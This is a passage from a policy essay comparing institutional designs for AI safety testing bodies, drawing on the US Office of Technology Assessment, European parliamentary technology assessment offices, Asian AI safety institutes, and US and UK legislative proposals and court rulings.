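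OTA's clients were also less varied than Bimber's argument suggests. Lewallen (2023), in *Expertise for emerging technology*, looked at every report OTA published and found that almost every committee had requested at least one, but that a few committees accounted for most of them. These tended to be less prestigious committees, whose leaders could use a report to raise their profile. Republicans had equal votes on OTA's board but less power to request studies, because Democrats controlled the House until 1995 and every House committee chair who could request one was a Democrat.

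The hardest case was President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, which concluded that a near-perfect shield was a very remote prospect. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

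Even when OTA recommended no policy, it had to say whether the technology was likely to work. An AI safety body would face this problem more often. If its testers find that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, the result will not be neutral for the company that wants to release the model, even if the report only lists policy options. Answering to many legislators can discourage analysts from adding their own politics to such a finding. It can also tempt them to soften the finding, and Bimber's argument is no reason to think they would resist.

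OTA's neutrality also did not stop Congress from withdrawing the office's funding in 1995. Cato Unbound argues that OTA had made few enemies but had not built a constituency to defend it. Bimber's strategy therefore better explains how an office can keep the trust of both parties than how it can keep its budget.

### How European parliaments do it

European parliaments began taking up the idea in the 1980s, but they differ widely in how much of the work legislators do. Nentwich's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* compares 15 such bodies, and the role of parliamentarians is one of its main criteria. In France, parliamentarians write the reports themselves. In the UK, parliamentary staff write them, and in Germany, parliament pays an outside institute to do so.

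| Body | Start | Who does the work | Who chooses topics | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST, France | 1983 | 18 deputies and 18 senators, with a small secretariat | The leadership of either chamber, or a committee | Both chambers |
| STOA, European Parliament | 1987 | Outside contractors and parliamentary staff | A panel of more than 20 members | The European Parliament |
| POST, UK | 1989 | Parliamentary staff, usually fewer than 20, and visiting doctoral students | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Both Houses |
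| TAB, Germany | 1990 | About a dozen researchers at an outside institute | Members from each party group, after proposals from committees | The Bundestag, roughly €2 million a year |
| Oficina C, Spain | 2021 | A small expert staff | The leadership of the lower house | The lower house and a public science foundation |

France's parliament created OPECST, its office for assessing scientific and technological choices, in July 1983, after members had struggled to judge the government's nuclear power programme. OPECST receives questions from the leadership of either chamber or from a chamber's committees. It appoints some of its own members as rapporteurs, often from different chambers and parties, and they begin with a short study of whether the subject is worth pursuing. If it is, they hold hearings, visit sites and can inspect the documents of state bodies. A council of 24 scientists advises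 them. The rapporteurs then present their report to the full office, which votes on whether to publish it.

Unlike OTA, OPECST makes recommendations in its reports. Its members sit in parliament and do not need to appear neutral to keep their jobs. Its 2024 report on generative AI had rapporteurs from the far-right National Rally, the conservative Republicans and the Socialists, so the recommendations had some support across the parties before anyone debated them.

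But these politicians are busy and rely on others for technical knowledge. In EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, OPECST describes close links with scientific organisations including the CEA, the state's nuclear research body. Those links give OPECST expertise, but it also has to assess the CEA's field.

The United Kingdom's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 as a charitable venture, because its supporters could not get public money. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001. Its board approves subjects that staff, members or committees have suggested. An adviser or a visiting doctoral student then interviews researchers, officials, companies and campaigners, and sends a draft to outside experts for review. The result is usually a briefing of about four pages that makes no recommendation.

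An MP can read a POST briefing before a debate, and POST can produce several in the time that OTA needed for one assessment, but the briefings go into less depth. POST explains what other people have found and could not check a company's claims about its own model.

Since 1990, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has paid a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), under contracts that normally last five years. Parliamentary committees and party groups propose subjects. A group of rapporteurs, one from each party group in the research committee, then chooses among these, normally by consensus. TAB's researchers design the study and commission reports from outside experts. The rapporteurs discuss the draft with the researchers, and the research committee decides whether to accept the final report and publish it as a parliamentary paper.

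Because the party groups choose subjects by consensus, the governing majority cannot fill the programme with ones that suit ministers, but any group can block a subject it dislikes. The contract protects the researchers in their daily work because a scientific institute employs them, but the Bundestag can choose another contractor when the contract expires. TAB can be fairly quick when members want it to be. It published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, five months after the chatbot's release.

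The European Parliament's panel, STOA, began as a pilot project in 1987 and combines parts of the French and German models. Its members come from several parliamentary committees and choose the subjects, but outside contractors and the parliament's research service write most of the studies. In 2019 STOA set up a centre for AI, which also produces studies and organises debates but does not test models.

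Smaller parliaments have found cheaper arrangements. Catalonia's parliament set up a council in 2008 with nine legislators and nine representatives of scientific institutions, according to its own account in TAB's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*. The two groups choose subjects together, and one of the institutions usually writes the report with its own staff. Before members debated a proposed ban on genetically modified crops, the council asked for three separate reports. It does not normally publish its reports, though, so outsiders cannot easily judge their quality.

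Spain's national parliament opened an office, Oficina C, in 2021, after scientists campaigned for one. One of its first reports, in 2022, covered AI in health care. The lower house shares the cost with a public foundation attached to the science ministry, so some of the money comes from the executive. The EPTA network now lists Spain and Luxembourg as members. Parliaments are still setting up these offices, even though some older ones, such as the Flemish parliament's institute, have closed.

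### Advice without the power to enforce

A US body that answers to Congress could test AI models, but it could not enforce the law against the companies that make them. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 law had capped the federal deficit for each year. If the deficit was about to exceed the cap, the Comptroller General, who heads the auditing agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), worked out the necessary spending cuts, and the president had to order them.

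The justices ruled this unconstitutional by seven votes to two. The president appoints the Comptroller General, but Congress can remove that officer by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress controls an officer it can remove. Deciding which cuts the law required was part of carrying out the law, and Congress may not control someone who does that.

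Justice Byron White disagreed. He thought Congress had little actual control over the Comptroller General, because it had never removed one and the president could veto a resolution to do so. The majority looked at formal independence instead, and its view is the law.

Congress could still give an AI safety body computers, specialists and a duty to report what they find. It could probably also let the body demand information. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that election commissioners, most of whom Congress had appointed, could not enforce the law but could investigate and gather information, as a congressional committee can. OTA's board had subpoena power. But Congress could not let its own testers fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, as the European Commission can. The testers would have to persuade Congress to legislate or an executive agency to act.

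Other constitutions set different limits, but parliaments elsewhere also have trouble getting the information they demand. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee used Parliament's powers to make a US software executive who was visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents, which it published the next month. However, the committee could not make Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, come to London to answer questions. A British parliamentary tester would have the same difficulty with AI companies based in California.

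### The campaign to revive OTA, and GAO's role

The 1972 Act still stands, so Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board. Supporters came close in 2019, when the House approved $6 million. The final 2020 budget left the money out and gave GAO an extra $40 million instead, some of it for scientific staff, as Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) reported. A review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended strengthening existing agencies, but the reviewers had not assessed whether to reopen OTA. One of them, Michael McCord, explained that Congress's choice not to reopen it for 25 years raised doubts about whether it would sustain a new office.

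Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has continued to ask Congress to fund OTA. Takano (2024) requested $6 million for the 2025 budget or, failing that, another study. Duffany reports that in May 2025, 34 House Democrats requested the same amount for 2026. After inflation, that amount would have been less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget, enough to start an office but not to match the old one. The budget Congress passed that November included no money for OTA.

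A defunded body can restart on a small budget. Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how federal agencies operate, in 1995, and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. OTA's larger problem is that its support has narrowed. Takano's 2019 bill to modernise it had 51 co-sponsors in the House, including one Republican. The version in the Congress of 2023–24 had 11, all Democrats. Thom Tillis, the Republican who had sponsored a companion bill in the Senate, did not plan to do so again in 2025. The office would need the trust of both parties, which would be harder to win if only one had supported its revival.

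GAO has taken over part of OTA's work. It began with a pilot study of biometric border controls in 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team, which planned to grow from 49 people to as many as 140. GAO said in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 assessments since the team began. It also produces reports on emerging technologies and two-page explainers, including one on AI agents.

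GAO has advantages over OTA as a home for AI testing. Its budget is about $800 million a year, so a legislature can evidently pay for a large expert body when it values the work. It also does some technical testing. The Congressional Research Service describes a GAO laboratory that evaluates computer and network security, whereas the law barred OTA from running any laboratory.

GAO is mainly an auditor, however, and McCord told Congress that it is better designed to review what agencies have done than to look ahead. It has no board of legislators split evenly between the parties, and the president nominates its head. Congress has set GAO's technology assessment role mostly through instructions attached to budgets, rather than by statute as it did for OTA. Graves and Schuman would keep GAO's team for work on federal programmes and create a smaller new office to study emerging technologies.

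GAO's funding is not secure either. In June 2025 a House committee approved cutting it by 49%, as Duffany reported in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (2025). Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, warned that the agency would have to cut its staff by 63% and curtail its investment in science and technology. Congress dropped the cut in November and kept the budget roughly level.

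Access would be a harder problem than money. GAO can demand records from federal agencies, but it has no general right to examine a private company's AI model. When it assessed the environmental effects of generative AI in 2025, it found that companies were generally not reporting details of their energy and water use, so its analysts had to work with estimates. A tester trying to judge whether a model is dangerous would need much more information from the same companies.

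## The case for an arm's-length body

Some findings would embarrass both the government and the opposition. Suppose both main parties have courted a country's leading AI company, and testers discover that its new model will help almost anyone write ransomware. A minister can delay a report from the ministry's own unit. Legislators can also delay a report from the legislature's own body, because in the United States, France and Germany a board or committee of legislators has had to approve publication. At an arm's-length body, people who are neither ministers nor legislators decide whether and when to publish.

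Supporters also want one body to serve government, parliament and the public, because all three may need the same test result. A minister may need it to negotiate with the system's developer, an opposition MP to amend a bill, and a hospital to decide whether to switch the system off. An arm's-length institute can take questions from all of them and give them the same answer.

An arm's-length body may have no audience that feels obliged to listen to it. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) compared technology assessment bodies in eight countries and regions. Many of the people involved valued parliamentary technology assessment in principle, but it had proved hard to win support for. New bodies had their best chance of getting started during public controversies about technology. Advanced AI is controversial, but the argument that gets a body founded may not secure its funding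 ten years later.

### Mapping what a body depends on

In *Embracing Variety*, Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich (2014) consider it misleading to call the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss institutes "independent", because all three depend on government money. Earlier researchers had used the word because the institutes sit outside parliament. *Embracing Variety* instead examines how far each of four "spheres" takes part in a body's work: parliament, government, science and technology, and society, which includes citizens, campaign groups and the media.

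They look for this involvement in nine places, which they call interaction mechanisms. Three concern the institution: its clients, funders and evaluators. Three concern the organisation: its board, work programme and staff. The last three concern individual projects: the team, the participants, and the people who advise on or review the work.

For each mechanism, a body divides 100% among the four spheres. It might decide that parliament has a 30% share in setting the work programme, science and society 35% each, and government none. Because the model gives all nine mechanisms equal weight, a sphere's overall share is the average of its nine percentages. The model then groups bodies by the spheres that have a large share. Four spheres allow fifteen combinations, five of which were found in practice.

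| Spheres most involved | Bodies, as classified in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Parliament | France, Finland, European Parliament |
| Parliament and science | Germany, UK, Catalonia, and OTA until 1995 |
| Parliament, science and society | Flanders until 2012, Denmark from 2012 |
| Science and government | Austria |
| All four | Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, and the US Government Accountability Office |

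The Rathenau Institute in The Hague, which studies the effects of science and technology on Dutch society, shows how the model works.

| Mechanism | Who takes part at the Rathenau Institute |
|---|---|
| Clients | Parliament, government and society |
| Funding | Government, through the national science academy |
| Evaluation | A committee that the government sets up every five years, with scientific, political and civil-society members |
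| Board | Mostly scientists, with some seats for civil society and no sitting MPs |
| Work programme | The institute and its board, after consulting outsiders |
| Staff | Mainly researchers, with some communication and project specialists |
| Projects | Researchers, joined by outside experts, interest groups or citizens as the subject requires |

Parliament is a client of the institute but has almost no part in running it, while scientists are involved in nearly everything. This became awkward in 2004, when the institute added a department to study the Dutch science system and so began to assess the community that hosts it and fills most of its board. Someone who checked only whether the institute was independent of ministers would miss this.

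The model is less good at showing which ties could close a body down. If a ministry provides all of an institute's money but plays no other part in its work, government scores 100% on funding and zero on the other eight mechanisms, for an overall share of 11%. Yet that ministry could close the institute by withdrawing its grant, as the Danish research ministry showed. The averages describe who shapes the work from day to day, but the funding row alone is a better guide to whether a body will last.

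The scores also came from the bodies themselves, and two of the model's three authors worked at institutes it classifies, van Est at Rathenau and Nentwich at its Austrian counterpart. The researchers checked the scores against detailed case descriptions and put them through several rounds of comment. Some bodies are still hard to place. The 2012 report grouped the European Parliament's panel with the German office, but two years later the researchers grouped it with the French one.

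### Four institutes that have tried it

Four small, rich European countries have the longest record of arm's-length technology assessment. The table gives the funding and board arrangements as Ganzevles and colleagues described them in 2014.

| Body | Start | Host | Funding | Board | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences | Government grant through the academy | Mostly scientists, whom the education minister appoints | Parliament, government, public |
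| TA-SWISS, Switzerland | 1992 | Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences | Federal money, in four-year periods | Steering committee, mostly scientists | Parliament, government, public |
| Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), Austria | 1994, from a research unit of 1988 | Austrian Academy of Sciences | The academy, and government and EU projects | Scientists only | Scientists, government, parliament, public |
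| Norwegian Board of Technology | 1999 | Its own secretariat | Government money set aside within a scientific institution | Mostly scientists, with civil society, whom the government appoints | Parliament, government, public |

The Dutch institute grew out of a committee on microelectronics that the physicist Gerhart Rathenau had chaired. The education minister created it as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, and it took Rathenau's name in 1994. Its main protection is that the academy stands between the ministry and the staff, so a minister who dislikes a report cannot reassign the researcher who wrote it. But the government funds the institute, appoints its board and chooses its evaluators, so over time it could change the institute a good deal without breaking any rule.

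TA-SWISS has more control over its own evaluation because its steering committee commissions the review. It began as a pilot project of the Swiss Science Council and later moved to the academies. The government submits TA-SWISS's mission and budget to parliament every four years. This gives staff time to finish a controversial study before anyone can punish them for it, but it also gives critics a regular opportunity to retaliate.

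In Austria, the academy has the most control over the institute. It sets up the institute's evaluation board, and no politician sits on the institute's own board. The institute's independence is weakest in its funding. The government is the largest sponsor and provides much of its money for particular projects, so the institute's three-year research programme partly follows the government's priorities. An institute like this can publish what it likes about a subject, but it may struggle to fund work on subjects that no ministry wants to pay for.

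The Norwegian government set up its Board of Technology at parliament's request. The board involves experts and interest groups throughout its projects, which makes it harder for a critic to dismiss the result as the opinion of a few officials. It has been willing to take on uncomfortable subjects, such as the regulation of online gambling in a country where the state owns the main gambling company. This is some evidence that the board is free to choose its topics, though choosing a topic is easier than publishing a finding that costs the treasury money.

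The Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss governments all fund their technology assessment institutes through an institution close to science. Ganzevles and colleagues regard this as a buffer against direct government influence. It stops a minister from threatening next month's salaries, but a government can still cut next year's budget, and the host institution may not fight hard for a small institute when its own grant is also at risk. Health technology assessment agencies, which advise on whether a health service should pay for a treatment, have some of the same protections, but much more industry money depends on their decisions.

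All four institutes outlasted OTA, and they have adapted to new subjects. Since 2017 the Austrian institute and a partner have sent Austria's parliament regular reports on emerging technologies. The Rathenau Institute published a survey of generative AI in December 2023. In 2024 the Norwegian board published a study of generative AI, and TA-SWISS published one on deepfakes. None of this work required a company to hand over an unreleased model, so the record is better evidence of whether such institutes can choose and publish their work than of whether they could test AI.

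### AI safety bodies with hosts outside the ministry

Singapore and South Korea have tried to put model testing in research institutions. In 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million from the state's media and technology regulator and its National Research Foundation. Lam Kwok Yan, a professor at the university, runs it. In 2025 Singapore led a joint test of AI agents by members of the international network, and the UK institute still listed Singapore as a member in 2026.

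Hosting a tester at a university has advantages. Its researchers can publish in journals, where other specialists will try to find mistakes, and they can keep their academic posts if the government loses interest in AI safety. But the Singaporean centre is still fairly close to the state. Government bodies funded it, the government gave it its safety role, and the education minister appoints the university's trustees. The government could also designate a different tester, and the centre would go back to being a research group.

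South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory under the science ministry. ETRI had considerable influence over the institute from the start. ETRI's president announced the search for the first director, as Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported in June 2024, and the institute's *AISI Career* page sends job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site.

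ETRI, which hosts the safety institute, also builds AI. Its published list of units includes the institute alongside two AI research laboratories and a division that commercialises ETRI's inventions. The testers are one step further from the minister than they would be in a ministry unit, but they have colleagues whose careers depend on AI selling well. That need not bias a test of an American model, though it could make the testers quite uncomfortable when they test ETRI's own work or the products of a Korean company that licenses it.

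When the institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, tried to reassure industry by saying that it was not a regulator. Kim also launched a consortium with 24 companies, universities and other organisations, and promised to share solutions so that safety rules would not become obstacles. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported that being an affiliate of ETRI had brought limitations, including too few staff for international work.

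Staffing was still a problem two years later. In October 2025 Kim expected funding to rise sharply in 2026 and planned to use the money to expand testing, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). But in September 2026 the institute had only six people doing technical evaluations. The Korean news outlet Edaily, in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), compared this with 34 in the United States and 200 in the UK. The UK institute's own website listed "more than 100" technical staff that June, so the British figure may include other staff, but the Korean team was far smaller by either count.

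The government's 2027 budget plan explains some of this. It gives AI safety and trust 27.4 billion won and AI performance and infrastructure more than 6 trillion won, over 200 times as much, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). A member of the governing party asked the science minister in parliament whether the government was pressing only the accelerator. ETRI can give the testers desks, computers and employment contracts, but it has no power to change the government's priorities.

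The institute was nonetheless testing Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cyber security, national security and autonomous action when a reporter visited in October (Jung, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*). In June it had signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI, which Park (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, described as an extension of an agreement between OpenAI and the science ministry from the previous October. The ministry's relationship with the company therefore came first, which supports the argument that developers deal more readily with governments. In November Kim, the institute's director, told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that a country moving to an AI society must give people somewhere to discuss the new worries it brings.

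Governments sometimes claim arm's-length status for bodies that have little independence. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office described the country's AI safety institute as a "public third-party body" that checks AI from a neutral position (*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, 2026). But the institute was created on a prime minister's orders and sits in an agency under the economy ministry. Thirteen government bodies take part in its work, including the police and the defence ministry, and the Cabinet Office was drafting the plan for its future. The institute may well be neutral between AI companies, but it is not a third party when the government itself wants to buy or promote an AI system.

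### What US law still allows

In the United States, the legal difficulty is whether Congress can stop a president from firing the head of a body whose findings the White House dislikes. For 90 years, Congress had reason to think it could. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against President Roosevelt for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, without a reason the law recognised. Congress then created many agencies whose members a president could remove only for faults such as neglect of duty.

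In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any fault. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision that would have protected her.

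Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people exercising it. Otherwise, in his view, voters cannot tell whom to blame when those people use it badly. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are truly independent, arguing that an agency that does not answer to the president often becomes more obedient to Congress. Ganzevles and colleagues make a similar complaint about the word "independent", but they do so to describe a body's ties more accurately, not to justify cutting one of them as Roberts did.

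Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that dozens of agencies had leaders with this protection, and that Congress had considered independence centrally important when it created them. The majority replied that popularity does not make a long-standing practice constitutional.

The ruling excludes one design for an AI safety body, a regulator whose members are protected from dismissal. The Court found that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, enforces them through its own hearings and sues companies for penalties. A commission that licensed AI models or fined their developers would do much the same. If Congress tried to protect its members from dismissal, the courts would probably strike out the protection and keep the rest of the commission, as they have done in earlier cases. The regulator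 Congress meant to keep at arm's length would then be embedded in the executive.

A body that only tests models and reports what it finds has a better chance of having a head who is protected from dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and cited the passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) about investigating and informing to help Congress do its work. But the Court did not say that the head of such a body could have that protection. It left the limits of executive power undecided, and Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part.

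The exception may also be narrow in practice. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and recommends improvements but cannot order anyone to make them. An AI safety body would be fairly similar. Its lawyers would want to show that it worked for Congress, and each test it ran for the Pentagon or the Commerce Department would weaken their argument. A US body may therefore have to give up serving the executive and the legislature at once, one of the main attractions of this placement, to protect its head from dismissal by the president.

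Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still have some protection from removal by the president. On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court let one of them, Lisa Cook, stay in her post after Trump had tried to remove her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. In a dissent quoted by the ABA Journal, Thomas called this "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch". Supporters of an independent AI agency might want to copy the central bank's structure, but Roberts tied the bank's possible exception to the national banks of the early republic, which presidents did not fully control, and an AI agency has no such precedent from that period.

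The remaining option is a host outside the government. Roberts mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts of America as organisations that hold charters from Congress without exercising executive power, and no president can dismiss a university's professors. But a university or non-profit tester would need companies' consent, or a federal agency willing to demand models on its behalf. A president could also stop funding the work, even without the power to fire the director. In 2025, the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, kept its charter and its own elected leaders. However, federal agencies cancelled many of the contracts that it and its sister academies relied on, and the academies laid off staff.

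## The case for dividing the work and fixing safeguards in law

Wherever a body sits, it is vulnerable to a prime minister, a legislature or the agencies that pay for its work. Supporters of a fourth view conclude that governments should worry less about placement and more about the rules that bind a body's sponsors. They also see no reason for one body to do everything.

### Three jobs for three bodies

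On this view, secret testing belongs near the executive, which holds the classified knowledge and can act on a warning. Public assessment covers questions such as how AI affects jobs or elections. It belongs with parliament or at arm's length from government, because it depends on open publication and on the trust of people who dislike the government. A third party audits the testers.

The auditor could repeat a sample of tests, compare the secret results with what the testers told ministers and parliament, and check whether the testers had treated some companies more leniently than others. It would need clearance to read the results, but it could publish its opinion of the methods without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

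Oversight of British intelligence already works roughly this way. The agencies answer to ministers, a committee of parliamentarians examines their policies and spending, and a senior judge inspects how they use surveillance powers and issues an annual report. In US aviation, one agency certifies aircraft and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, including whether the certifiers made mistakes. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely.

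The public assessors, however, would know only what the testers chose to tell them, unless the law entitled them to the test results. Dividing the work therefore makes written rules more important.

### Six safeguards

A founding statute stops a minister from closing a body by announcement, or from renaming it and narrowing its remit, as Peter Kyle did with the UK institute. This protection is stronger in the United States, where a president often lacks the votes to repeal a law, than in the UK, where a government with a large majority usually has them.

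A fixed term for the head makes it harder for a minister to replace someone who brings bad news, but the law also has to limit the grounds for removal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot restrict the grounds for removing most people who exercise executive power.

Joint appointment guards against the choice of a loyalist. The UK's chief public auditor is appointed only if the prime minister and the opposition MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee agree on a name and the House of Commons approves it. The auditor serves a single ten-year term, so has no reappointment to seek. But a post may stay empty if the two sides cannot agree.

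A duty to publish within a set time stops a government from withholding a finding until it no longer matters. In October 2019 Parliament's intelligence committee sent Boris Johnson, then prime minister, a report on Russian interference. Johnson did not clear it until after the December election, and the public first read it the following July. An AI safety body would need some exceptions, such as a delay while a company fixes a flaw that criminals could use. The law would have to list these exceptions, and the auditor could check that ministers did not apply them too broadly.

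A multi-year budget, which TA-SWISS already has, protects a body from quick budget cuts meant to punish it. It also lets testers sign long contracts for computing power and offer specialists more than a year's work. No legislature can bind its successors, so a determined government can still change the arrangement, but it has to do so in public.

A legal right of access to models constrains developers rather than the sponsor. It stops them from refusing a test or delaying it until just before release. The UK institute met refusals early. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

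Even a legal right of access has limits outside the United States and China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models come from firms in those two countries, beyond UK jurisdiction. A British law could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might then delay its launch there.

### What American proposals would put into law

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and took its present name in 2025, has no founding statute. On 18 June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) to establish the center in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

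A more ambitious plan came from a policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The centre would need only a few hundred advanced chips, but it would have to keep them somewhere very secure. Some tests require holding a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which foreign spies would want to steal.

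| Safeguard | Obernolte's bill, as introduced | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Yes, expiring after five years | Five years at first, then permanent for core functions |
| Fixed-term head | No | Not proposed |
| Joint appointment | No, the commerce secretary appoints | Not proposed |
| Duty to publish | No, the director may publish evaluations | Annual report to Congress |
| Multi-year budget | Permission to spend $20 million a year | Multi-year funding with its own budget line |
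| Right of access | No, agreements are voluntary | The White House would study whether the centre needs one |

Both plans leave the head of the centre under the executive's control. CAISI+ would bring that person closer to the president, as principal adviser on AI risks with the right to put warnings into the daily intelligence briefing. But it would divide the work more than Obernolte's bill would. Congress's auditors at GAO would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would judge the quality of its science.

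Under the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the centre could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the related activity. Companies would share more under these rules. But if a developer's files showed that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, the centre could warn the National Security Council, while a regulator would have to find the evidence elsewhere before acting. It is unclear from the text whether these restrictions also cover conclusions that the testers draw from a company's files.

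Funding was the most difficult issue in committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap of 15 on experts hired outside the normal pay rules. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the centre should perhaps get even more than the amendments offered. The committee unanimously approved the $20 million.

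Obernolte is also working on a wider bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre until 2029, according to FedScoop. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft too would let the commerce secretary appoint the director.

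The bill they later introduced divides the work differently. Cybersecurity Dive reports that large developers would have to hire independent organisations, licensed by the centre, to check their safety frameworks. These auditors would have a right to see company materials and would report to the centre. No other American plan comes as close to guaranteeing access, but the right belongs to private auditors whom the developers choose. Financial auditing works the same way, and auditors who want to keep a client have sometimes missed large frauds. The bill provides for audits of companies, while supporters of the fourth view want someone to audit the government's testers as well.

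None of these bills had enough support to move forward by mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats then take the majority. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

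The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, joins people who distrust the president in supporting a statute. It wants to protect the centre's current mission from "political turnover". Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, propose a budget of $50–100 million a year and a quarterly report on international competition in AI. The report would have a classified annex and go to security officials and leaders of congressional committees.

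They would also have Congress forbid the centre from any work related to diversity, equity and inclusion. As a warning, they cite a 2023 framework from the centre's parent agency that told developers how to deal with harmful bias. Such a ban would survive a change of president, so it can protect testers from the next government's politics. But it would also fix the present government's politics in law, because it would stop a later government from asking the centre to test for discrimination.

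The same proposal would make the centre a "front door" where companies can ask for help, including with deregulation. The people who test a company's model would then also advocate for that company in government, a combination that dividing the work is meant to avoid.

### The British argument over an AI bill

The UK's abandoned plan for an independent institute would also have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Calls for similar measures have continued, and on 7 September 2026 speakers at an event in Parliament asked for a statutory footing for the institute and licences for advanced AI, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*.

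A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, which are mostly outside the institute's remit. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants the new regulator to have "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

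The business committee's November report comes closer to the institute's own work. It lists missing safeguards, including independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt a release. It would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. That would keep the testers out of the political decision, though ministers could still ignore the testers.

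The government was due to reply to the human rights committee by 14 November. It had still not published a reply, according to the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted by the campaign group Open Rights Group on 1 December. Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated at the end of November that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

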